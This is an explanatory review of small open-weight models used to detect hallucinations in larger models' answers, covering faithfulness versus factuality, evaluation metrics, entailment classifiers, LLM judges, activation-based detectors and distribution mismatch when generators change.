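# Small open models as hallucination judges for larger models, and the problem of distribution mismatch

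## What it means for a small model to judge a large one

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present as fact a statement that is false or that the evidence they were given does not support. One common safeguard is a second model, the detector, which reads the output of the first model, the generator, and scores how likely it is to contain a hallucination. A detector that gives its verdict in words is also called a judge. In many systems the judge is far smaller than the generator and has open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

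A bank's employees might ask an assistant questions about compliance rules. A search step finds relevant passages in the bank's documents and sends them, with the question, to a large closed model, which an outside company runs and customers can reach only over the internet. The large model then writes an answer. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before the employee sees the answer, a model with four billion parameters (the numbers set during training) reads the passages, question and answer on the bank's own hardware and returns a score. If the score passes a cut-off, the system withholds the answer. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge of this size for this kind of use, and its first author works at a bank.

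Large models still make enough of these errors to justify a check. In RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers by six models, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contained unsupported content. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, found rates above 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, when they summarised long and difficult articles. Vectara measured these rates with its own detector, so the detector's false alarms and misses affect them.

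### Why use a small open judge

The most obvious reasons to use a small model as the judge are money and time, since the check runs on every answer while a user waits. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that a detector built on a three-billion-parameter model took about 60 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics card. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for serving language models, reports that its checking pipeline, HaluGate, typically adds 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases. By its figures, the same check with GPT-4 takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents. The project is reporting on its own product, and GPT-4 is an old and expensive model to compare it with. Still, at one cent per check, a service that sends a million answers a day would spend $10,000 a day on checking.

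Small models lose less accuracy as judges than one might expect, at least when trained for the job. Bergeron and colleagues tested HalluGuard, which has four billion parameters, on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It reached 75.7% balanced accuracy (defined below), where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o reached 75.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.2%. HalluGuard's base model scored 73.8% before the extra training, while Llama 3.2 1B, a general model with one billion parameters, scored 50.3%. The large models in that comparison date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's best models would judge.

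Privacy is another reason to use an open judge, since regulated firms often have to keep processing on their own premises. According to NVIDIA's documentation for Lynx, an open judge with 8 or 70 billion parameters, users can host it wherever they like. This reason is weaker for the bank, which has already sent its passages to the company that runs the generator, so a local judge only avoids a second disclosure. The privacy argument applies fully only when the generator also runs in-house or when the judge consults records that the generator never received.

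Downloaded weights also stay the same until their owner replaces them, while a model behind someone else's interface may change. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models returned outputs that differed statistically from those of the reference weights. Changes that look trivial can affect a detector whose cut-off was tuned before the change. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their detector at a different numerical precision from the one used to fit it, its ability to rank unsupported answers above supported ones fell by between 0.02 and 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even if the judge stays the same, the generator's provider can still change the generator.

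Finally, many detectors can't be used on a closed generator because they read its activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and a commercial interface does not expose them. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) adds two cases in which reading activations is possible but unattractive. A system that sends requests to several generators would need a separate detector for each, and running a very large generator a second time for detection may double an already high cost. A separate judge needs only the finished text and whatever evidence goes with it.

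### Checking against a source and checking against the world

"Hallucination detection" covers two tasks, and a judge that does one well may be useless at the other. The first is checking faithfulness, which is whether an answer agrees with a supplied source. The second is checking factuality, which is whether an answer agrees with the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes explicit that an output that departs from its source is unfaithful even if it is correct. An answer can also be faithful but false, as when the source is a bank's rulebook and the answer repeats a mistake in it.

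Bergeron and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a short news item reporting that Apple shares hit a record high after strong international sales, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion. The claim that the shares fell sharply contradicts the item. The item neither supports nor contradicts the claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped drive the rise. This second claim may well be true, but a faithfulness judge should still flag it, because it would mislead a reader who trusts the answer to reflect the document.

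Papers on this subject use the same terms for different things. Bergeron and colleagues call a contradiction "intrinsic" and an unsupported addition "extrinsic", whereas vLLM uses "extrinsic" for an answer that contradicts the data in front of the model. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this ambiguity. The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, uses it for any incorrect answer, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows earlier work in reserving it for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define "faithfulness" as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which combines the two tasks of checking an answer against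 the facts and checking it against a source. A detector's accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing which definition its labels follow.

To check faithfulness, the judge has to work out whether the answer follows from the passage. In easy cases, it needs no knowledge of the subject. If a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and the answer gives 1950, the judge only has to compare the dates. Harder cases require calculation or outside knowledge. One question in Sardana's benchmark asks for the yearly interest on $329,897 thousand of redeemed debt at 6.2%. The source never states the answer, so the judge must multiply to get about $20,450 thousand. In another case, the source explains that nitrogen-fixing bacteria live on the roots of leguminous plants, and the answer gives corn and wheat as examples. To catch the error, the judge must know that corn and wheat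 are not legumes. Faithfulness checking therefore needs some reasoning and a much smaller amount of background knowledge.

To check an answer against the world, a judge must have stored the relevant fact or be able to look it up, and small models store far fewer facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without documents to consult, on 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned facts on which web sources disagree. A reply failed if it gave none of the verified answers or included an incorrect one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 2–3% of the questions, Qwen3.5-4B on 51% and Qwen3.5-2B on 81%. Recalling a date is harder than recognising one, so these figures probably overstate how often a small judge would fail when given a candidate answer, but they still make it a poor choice for checking obscure claims from memory. Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues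 released HDM-2, an open three-billion-parameter detector meant to check answers against both supplied context and common knowledge, but their example of common knowledge is a widely known fact, the founding of America in 1776. When a factual question arrives and there is no tool output to compare the answer with, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified instead of trying to check it.

The two tasks also interfere with each other within a single judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judge models to grade against the reference supplied. Grading became much less reliable because the judges fell back on what they had learned in training, and common prompt changes did not fix this. The experiment used short reference answers, not long documents, but a judge at the bank may likewise flag an answer that correctly reports the bank's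 rules if those rules differ from ordinary practice.

### Measuring a detector

The following invented counts are for a detector that checked 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. This 10% error rate is close to GPT-4's in RAGTruth.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Ordinary accuracy is 88%, which is lower than the 90% that a detector would score by flagging nothing. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of flagging nothing by averaging the accuracy on correct answers (90%) and on wrong ones (70%). It is 80% here and 50% for a detector that flags nothing.

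Most detectors return a score, and the counts in the table depend on the chosen cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without a cut-off. If every wrong answer is paired with every correct one, giving 90,000 pairs in this example, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the more suspect score, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC does not guarantee good decisions at a particular cut-off. In RAGTruth tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, their best single detector had a higher AUROC than a rival, 0.894 to 0.864, but did worse at the default cut-off.

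That second comparison used F1, which many papers report and which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong. F1 depends heavily on how common errors are. In the table, precision is 70 out of 160 and F1 is 0.54. If the same detector judged 500 wrong and 500 correct answers, with its detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, F1 would rise to 0.78. F1 scores from generators with different error rates are therefore not comparable, which is a problem when measuring how a change of generator affects a detector.

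Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Rathmayr and colleagues treat the hallucinated answer as positive, so the detection rate is their true positive rate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, treat the correct answer as positive, so the detection rate is their true negative rate, or TNR. The detector in the table has a "true positive rate" of 70% under one convention and 90% under the other. Confusing the two is easy and can make a poor detector look good. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which also counts correct work as positive, tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge of mathematical solutions. The model marked nearly all of them as correct, so it had a high true positive rate but missed the errors of stronger models. Balanced accuracy and AUROC are the same under both conventions, provided the direction of the score is reversed along with the label.

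### Two ways the arrangement can fail

Suppose the bank's judge detected 70% of hallucinations in its developers' tests but detects only 40% of those from the bank's own assistant. Two quite different explanations are possible for the drop.

A small judge can fail for two reasons. The first is distribution mismatch, a difference between the outputs and errors it was trained on and those it meets in use. Singh and colleagues, for example, trained detectors on source documents cut to 1,200 characters and tested them on documents averaging about 3,000. Their detectors scored 5 to 8 percentage points below an established one, which they attributed to this difference in length. The second is a capability gap, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to recognise an error, regardless of its training data. For example, a two-billion-parameter judge cannot tell that a fluent answer gives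 the wrong opening year for a small museum if it has never stored the year and has no document that states it.

Researchers disagree about how much mismatch to expect from a new generator. Sardana warns that detectors trained on the errors of certain models may do worse when later models err differently. Singh and colleagues argue, in effect, that hallucination depends on how well an answer fits its source, so it should matter little which model wrote the answer. This argument is reasonable for faithfulness but weaker for factuality. Their own trouble with document length also shows that a detector can depend on features of its training data unrelated to the generator.

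The distinction matters because new training data can repair a mismatch. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, studied customer-service conversations from four large brands and found that adding a small amount of data from that setting to public datasets helped. Singh and colleagues found that their detector did better on RAGTruth when trained only on RAGTruth than when trained on five datasets together, in 35 of 36 comparisons, though the gains were mostly small. They also expect that training on longer documents would remove most of their detector's shortfall, which is plausible but not yet shown.

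The same treatment may not close a capability gap. Drawing on earlier measurements, Li estimates that a language model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a founding year somewhere in the last five centuries takes about nine bits. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no measurable increase over time in the number of facts that a model of a given size holds. Reasoning skill per parameter, by contrast, has risen quickly. So a newer judge of the same size may close a gap in reasoning, but a gap in rare knowledge calls for a larger judge or a document against which the judge can check the answer for faithfulness. Extra training could teach the judge particular facts, but the bank does not know in advance which facts its generator will get wrong.

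Training a judge on errors it cannot recognise carries a further risk. The judge may learn to separate wrong answers from correct ones by topic, length or phrasing, because training rewards any cue that predicts the labels. Its score on similar data would then improve even though it still could not recognise the errors, and the gain could disappear when the generator changes.

It is often impossible to tell from a single poor result why a judge failed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges grade more accurately on questions they can answer themselves, which suggests that capability matters. But when Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to judge mathematical solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones written by Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger model's mistakes may be beyond the judge's reasoning ability, or they may be of a kind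 it has rarely encountered. Training the judge on some of these mistakes and testing it on new problems would help distinguish between the two explanations.

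## How a small model reads another model's answer for errors

The errors a judge can catch depend partly on how it reads. Suppose the bank's rulebook contains this sentence: "Employees must report gifts worth more than $100 within 10 working days and keep the receipt for 15 months." An employee asks about the deadline, and the assistant answers: "You must report a gift worth more than $100 within 15 working days." The only error is the number 15, which appears in the source as the number of months to keep the receipt.

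### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. In hallucination detection, the premise is the source and the hypothesis is the answer. The method comes from research on natural language inference, where datasets label each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Detectors usually merge the last two labels, since both mean the answer is unfaithful.

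A well-known example is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. Vectara built the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, on a small T5 language model from Google. The software inserts both texts into a fixed prompt for judging whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. The model processes the prompt once and produces two numbers, one for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent", rather than a written reply. The software converts these to probabilities and uses the probability of "consistent" as the score, which falls between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, a score of 0.2 would stop the gift answer, and a score of 0.7 would let the wrong deadline through. Neither score would show the employee which part of the answer was in doubt.

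In Vectara's published examples, the statement that the capital of France is Paris scores 0.01 when the premise says the capital is Berlin. The classifier follows the source even when the source is false, as a faithfulness check should. "I am in California" scores 0.13 given "I am in United States". The reverse inference scores only 0.65, although being in California guarantees being in the United States. Sardana describes an HHEM score of 0.8 as an 80% probability that the answer is consistent, but the low score for a certain inference is a reason to check that interpretation on one's own data before choosing a cut-off.

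Long sources cause difficulties for small classifiers. The first HHEM could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. HHEM-2.1-Open has no fixed limit, but Vectara acknowledges that Google trained the underlying T5 mostly on short texts, and recommends its own commercial version for demanding uses. AlignScore, another entailment classifier, cuts the source up instead. As Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe it, AlignScore divides the source into pieces of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every piece, keeps each sentence's best score and averages the results:

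score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ A(dⱼ, sᵢ)

Here n is the number of sentences, sᵢ is a sentence of the answer, dⱼ is a piece of the source, and A is the classifier's score for the pair. Both the average and the maximum can hide an error. If the sentence with the wrong deadline scores 0.05 and nine correct sentences score 0.95, the average is still 0.86. With the maximum, one piece of the source with similar wording is enough to give a false sentence a high score. The maximum also gives a low score to a true sentence that draws on two pieces, since neither piece supports it alone.

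Small judge models are particularly weak at handling small changes to numbers and names. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct claim that some mountains are typically 2,000 ft high, but 0.02 to the same claim without the comma in the number. It gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze". On larger sets of altered claims, its AUROC was 0.86 for numbers and 0.64 for names. Wang and colleagues then trained a similar classifier on cleaner data plus about 40,000 examples in which a language model had altered or rephrased names and numbers. Its AUROC was 0.92 for numbers and 0.85 for names. The test examples were made the same way as the added training examples, so the gain could be smaller on mistakes that a generator makes naturally.

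*MiniCheck* (2024) describes training data for checking claims that combine several facts from different parts of a document. In one procedure, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes one document that includes all these sentences and another that omits one of them. The same claim is labeled supported for the first document and unsupported for the second, so the classifier cannot succeed by learning what false claims sound like. A second procedure deletes sentences from real documents and uses GPT-4 to determine which facts lose their support.

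The largest MiniCheck model in that paper, with 770 million parameters, was trained on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing inference dataset. It came close to GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact and cost about 1/400 as much. But the synthetic examples mostly train the classifier to detect missing evidence, which is a different kind of error from a deadline copied from the wrong half of a sentence. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the synthetic errors resemble those of any particular generator.

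### Splitting an answer into claims

A detector can score an answer as a whole, sentence by sentence or fact by fact. The gift answer contains at least two facts, the $100 threshold and the 15-day deadline. Scoring them separately would show that the source supports the first but not the second, so splitting can locate an error even when the classifier gives no explanation. But splitting also requires many more checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

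The system must then combine the claim scores into one decision. The strictest rule passes an answer only if every claim passes. This avoids the averaging problem but multiplies false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 46% of fully correct 20-claim answers (1 − 0.97²⁰). A team that tunes its cut-off on single claims may therefore block far more answers than it expects.

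The evidence on whether splitting improves accuracy is mixed. *MiniCheck* reports that breaking sentences into facts changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered that of the largest MiniCheck model by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found larger effects when they compared scoring whole summaries with scoring individual claims. Averaged over four datasets, splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore's larger version from 58.3% to 65.2% and that of a 355-million-parameter MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck from 73.5% to 71.2%.

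These results are consistent if small classifiers benefit mostly from having the answer split into single sentences, since the *MiniCheck* experiment started from single sentences. The gain Tamber and colleagues found also relied on Llama 3.3 70B to extract the claims, a model hundreds of times larger than the classifiers it helped.

Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. "It is due within 15 working days" means little without the sentence before it. *MiniCheck* tested having GPT-4 rewrite each sentence to stand alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy. In many cases the classifier could apparently infer what "it" referred to because the document was about the same thing.

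### Judges that write out a verdict

A judge that gives its verdict in words is an ordinary language model with instructions. It reads the source, the question and the answer, then writes a reply one token at a time. For the gift answer, a good reply would explain that the document allows 10 working days for reporting and that the 15 refers to months of keeping the receipt, so the answer fails. A poor reply might note that the document mentions 15 and pass the answer. In both cases a person can read what the judge wrote before its verdict, which may show where the verdict came from. If the judge writes its verdict first, it cannot use the explanation to reach it.

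The simplest judge is a general model with a suitable prompt. In Sardana's example, the model explains its reasoning and then rates its confidence in the answer from 1 to 5. Such a scale produces many tied scores and allows only four possible cut-offs. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Tamber and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B two prompts for judging whole summaries, its average balanced accuracy was 67.4% with one and 75.3% with the other.

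Examples in the prompt can help more than better instructions. In FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues showed the judge summaries of the same article by nine other models, with the errors people had marked in them. On FaithBench, a deliberately difficult set of summaries, Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.9% balanced accuracy, compared with about 53% when it judged whole summaries without examples. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing over its best ordinary prompt. The method needs human labels for each source document, which may be practical for a bank whose employees keep asking about the same pages of a rulebook.

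Fine-tuning builds the task into the model's weights. Patronus AI made Lynx by training Llama 3 models on question-answering datasets with answers labeled for correctness. Under its instructions, an answer must not contradict the document or add to it, and Lynx writes its reasoning and a verdict of PASS or FAIL. Prometheus 2, another fine-tuned judge, also takes a scoring guide that defines each score from 1 to 5.

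In Sardana's benchmark, Prometheus was among the best detectors on medical questions. On FinQA, whose financial questions often require arithmetic, the prompted GPT-4o mini did better than the specially trained detectors. Training a model to write verdicts does not necessarily teach it to calculate, so the trained detectors' weaker results on FinQA look more like a capability gap than distribution mismatch, though the benchmark cannot separate the two.

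Fine-tuning helps most clearly when the test data resembles the training data. According to *RAGTruth* (2024), a Llama-2-13B judge trained on that benchmark's data reached an F1 of 78.7%, against 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo with only a prompt. The same six models generated the answers in both the training and test sets, so the result does not show how well the judge would detect errors in other models' answers.

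FaithLens, a more recent judge with eight billion parameters, gives both a verdict and an explanation. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger open model, write reasoning, explanations and verdicts for existing document–claim pairs. They discarded examples with the wrong verdict and those whose explanation did not raise the probability that a smaller model assigned to the right label. To stop easy examples from dominating, they also kept an example only if showing it to that smaller model helped with at least half of a varied set of other cases.

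After training FaithLens on the remaining data, Si and colleagues improved it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and training favours those that earn more reward. A response earned one point for the right verdict, one if its explanation led an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to the right verdict, and one for correct formatting. They report that FaithLens then beat GPT-5.2 and o3 on average across 12 sets of faithfulness tests.

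The reward for explanations is clever but limited, because an explanation that only stated the right verdict confidently could also persuade the weaker model. The reward therefore favours explanations that are useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that they describe how FaithLens reached its decision.

A judge can reason fluently and still miss a wrong number. *FRED* (2025) reports that detectors fine-tuned from Microsoft's Phi-4 models were usually right when they flagged a numerical error in financial text, but could miss a notable share of these errors. For the bank, such a judge would raise few false alarms about deadlines but would miss some incorrect deadlines.

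### Reading the reader's own activations

The proxy analyser of Singh and colleagues runs a small language model over the source, the question and the finished answer in a single pass, without generating any text. Software records the small model's activations, and a separate classifier uses them to estimate whether the answer contains a hallucination. The approach assumes that a model processes a sentence differently when the source supports it, whichever model wrote the sentence.

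Language models of this kind process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which researchers associate with stored knowledge. Singh and colleagues compute eighteen signals, mostly from these parts.

| Signals | What they measure |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The size of the reader's internal representation at each layer; how strongly each head attends to the source, and how widely it spreads its attention; the size of each feed-forward block's output |
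| 5–7 | How early the reader settles on its predictions; how surprising it finds the answer; three combinations of source attention and feed-forward activity |
| 8–10 | One minus the HHEM-2.1 score; the length of the answer relative to the source; the overlap in words |
| 11–15 | Averages, ratios and trends of internal signals across layers |
| 16–18 | The minimum, variance and trend of source attention over the course of the answer |

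Two of the signals have a value for every layer, and two have a value for every head in every layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers with 28 heads each, the eighteen signals produce 1,647 numbers per answer. Four standard classifiers take these numbers as input, and a fifth combines their outputs into one score.

Singh and colleagues report that source attention and its spread account for over 88% of the importance that one of these classifiers, a random forest, assigned to its inputs. They take this as evidence that the two signals matter most. But these signals also make up 85% to 96% of the inputs, depending on the reader, so their share would be about that large if every input were equally useful. Attention is also an imperfect measure of agreement. In the gift example, the reader might attend strongly to the rulebook sentence even though the answer misstates it.

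The training data had 72,135 samples from five datasets, including 15,090 answers from RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues set aside 15% of the samples for testing and another 15% for tuning. They tried seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a general classifier on all five datasets and a specialist on RAGTruth alone. The table gives the specialist's results on RAGTruth and the general classifier's results on LLM-AggreFact, which they kept out of training.

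| Reader | AUROC on RAGTruth | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.825 | 67.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.818 | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.814 | 67.8% |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.822 | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.834 | 69.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.819 | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.836 | 69.9% |

All seven readers beat ReDeEP, a detector that reads the generator's internals and whose AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.73 to 0.75. Reader size made little difference. A half-billion-parameter reader did almost as well as one eighteen times larger. The 3B LLaMA outperformed the 8B one by 0.003, which Singh and colleagues call striking, but with about 2,260 test answers, chance alone can shift an AUROC by roughly 0.01.

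On LLM-AggreFact, which was new to them, the readers scored 5.1 to 7.9 points below MiniCheck's 75.0%. MiniCheck is a simpler method, with 770 million parameters and no need for access to activations. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the longer documents. Depending on the reader, six to nine signals reversed direction, so values that had indicated a hallucination on the original test data now indicated a correct answer. Word overlap is the easiest of these to understand, because an answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with a source three times as long, however faithful it is.

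The RAGTruth results may also be somewhat too high. Tamber and colleagues state that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on RAGTruth's training set, which *LUMINA* (2025) reports contains 15,090 answers. Singh and colleagues used the same number of answers and divided them into training, tuning and test sets. Vectara therefore probably trained HHEM, which supplies signal 8, on the answers later used for testing. The effect may be small, since all the signals other than attention account for at most 12% of the importance in the random forest. Repeating the test without signal 8 would show whether it inflated the results.

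A second overlap arises because RAGTruth contains six answers to every query, one from each generator. Singh and colleagues do not say whether they kept the six together when they divided the data. If they assigned answers at random, 99.8% of the test answers would share their query and documents with at least one training answer.

Singh and colleagues claim that their detector is independent of the generator, both because it needs no access to the generator and because its accuracy does not depend on which model wrote the answer. The first point is plainly true. To support the second, they present a table of AUROCs for GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, in which the specialist beats the general classifier for every generator. Even if these results are taken at face value, they do not test accuracy on held-out generators, because the training data included answers by all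 six models.

The table has a more serious flaw, which the paper discloses among its limitations. The processed dataset did not record which model wrote each answer, so Singh and colleagues divided the test answers into "synthetic groupings" of 377. The row for GPT-4 therefore does not measure GPT-4's answers, and the table provides no evidence about differences between generators. For the same reason, the 35 wins in 36 comparisons mentioned earlier do not confirm that the specialist's advantage on RAGTruth holds across generators. The advantage is still real, since it also appears for all seven readers on the undivided test set.

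LLM-AggreFact comes closer to a proper test because it includes answers from models whose answers weren't in the training data. But its documents and tasks are also new, so the drop in performance could come from any of these changes. A cleaner test would be to recover the labels showing which model wrote each answer, train the judge without GPT-4's answers, and then measure its performance on those answers.

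### Signals that stay with the generator

The methods described so far use only the finished text and its source. A generator also produces evidence of its own uncertainty as it writes, but most of that evidence is missing from the text. For example, when the bank's assistant wrote "15", it may have given that number a probability of 48% and "10" a probability of 45%, but the finished sentence doesn't show how close the two were.

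*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses these probabilities to detect hallucinations. At each step, it records the probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 leading alternatives, and adds five summary numbers such as the spread of probability among the alternatives. A neural network with only five million parameters processes the sequence in both directions. It averages its internal responses at the 15% of positions where they are strongest, and uses the result to estimate the probability of a hallucination. The sequence contains information that an overall average would lose. In the paper's tests, detectors that reduced the sequence to summary statistics scored at least 12 points lower on macro-F1, an F1 score averaged over correct and hallucinated answers.

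For their main results, however, Shapiro and colleagues passed existing answers through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability it assigned to each token, instead of using probabilities from the models that wrote the answers. In this form HALT is another proxy reader and can check a closed generator, but it measures Llama's uncertainty rather than the generator's. Llama may give "15" a low probability when the generator gave it a high one, or a high probability when the generator gave another token almost the same probability as "15".

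This version scored 67.0 on macro-F1 on a benchmark covering ten kinds of task, compared with 61.9 for a text classifier that Shapiro and colleagues trained on the same data. Much of its advantage came from reasoning tasks. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.71, well below the 0.83 of LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained specifically on RAGTruth. A classifier that compares the two texts directly therefore appears to be the better choice for checking an answer against a document.

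HALT also depends heavily on which model supplies the probabilities. When Shapiro and colleagues trained it on Llama's probabilities and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B's, macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above the 0.507 of weighted random guessing. They recommend training a separate detector for each model, which takes minutes on one graphics card. A team that feeds HALT the generator's own probabilities would have to retrain it when the generator changes, but a team that uses HALT as a proxy would not, because it can keep the same reader.

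Repeated sampling provides a different kind of evidence. Semantic entropy starts by asking the generator the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "ten days" and "10 days" count as the same. It then measures how evenly the answers fall into the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of probability in group c. If six of ten equally weighted samples give a 10-day deadline and four give 15, H is 0.67, which signals uncertainty. If all ten wrongly give 15, H is 0, so the method cannot catch mistakes that the generator makes consistently. It also multiplies the compute needed for generation. A judge that receives only one finished answer cannot compute semantic entropy, and sampling from a small local model would measure that model's uncertainty instead of the generator's.

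The generator's hidden states (its internal activations) are the hardest of these signals to obtain. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how much access to them helps. They compared 16 detectors, grouped by what they need from the generator, on 17 datasets, using answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for RAGTruth questions, with the lowest and highest AUROC across the four generators.

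| Evidence from the generator | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Its stated confidence | Verbalized confidence | 0.60–0.68 |
| Text of repeated samples | SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.61–0.71 |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity | 0.62–0.74 |
| Repeated samples with probabilities | Semantic entropy | 0.51–0.61 |
| Hidden states | CCS | 0.54–0.57 |
| Hidden states | MIND | 0.63–0.84 |

More access to the generator raised the best score but did not reliably produce good results. MIND, which reads hidden states, reached 0.84 on Qwen3-14B, but CCS, which also reads them, did worse than asking the generator how confident it was. Across all tasks, the three levels of access (text, probabilities and internal states) had almost the same average AUROC on Llama 3.2 3B, between 0.659 and 0.665. Semantic entropy did poorly on RAGTruth despite the extra computation needed for sampling, perhaps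 because the generator can depart from the source in the same way in every sample.

The comparison somewhat favours hidden states, because several of the hidden-state detectors were trained on labelled answers by the same generator on the same dataset, while the probability-based detectors had no training. Li and colleagues also did not include a separate judge that compares an answer with its source, so the bank cannot tell from their results whether access to its generator's internals would be more useful than a good text-only judge.

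## How detection changes as the generator gets stronger

Suppose the bank replaces the model behind its assistant with a stronger one and keeps the same judge. The new model makes fewer mistakes, but the judge may catch a smaller share of them. Researchers have studied this with summaries, which a judge can check against a document, and with solutions to problems, which it has to check by reasoning. The detection rate can fall in both cases, but the evidence is much clearer for solutions.

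### Early evidence from news summaries

In early tests of detectors, researchers paid little attention to which model had written the text. By 2022, they had published at least nine datasets of news summaries with human labels for factual errors, and they compared detectors by their average scores on such collections. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine of these datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and regrouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were then the best summarisers available.

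For detectors that return a score, Tang and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each group of models in each dataset, using summaries set aside for this purpose, so a detector whose scores had only shifted up or down on newer summaries would not have lost accuracy. The table shows balanced accuracy for five of the nine detectors on summaries from CNN/DM (articles from CNN and the Daily Mail) and XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries).

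| Detector | CNN/DM, oldest models | CNN/DM, newest models | XSum, oldest models | XSum, newest models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 74.3% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On CNN/DM, all nine detectors did worse on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest, by roughly 10 points on average. QAFactEval, which turns a summary into questions and checks the answers against the article, fell from first place to fifth. Average scores hid this decline because the oldest models wrote about 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries. A new detector could rank higher by getting better at catching errors that current summarisers no longer made.

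XSum shows no such decline, perhaps because the detectors' accuracy was already low. No detector scored above 68% on the oldest models' summaries. XSum summaries reword their articles heavily and contain more errors, and Tang and colleagues suggest that this makes even the correct ones hard to verify.

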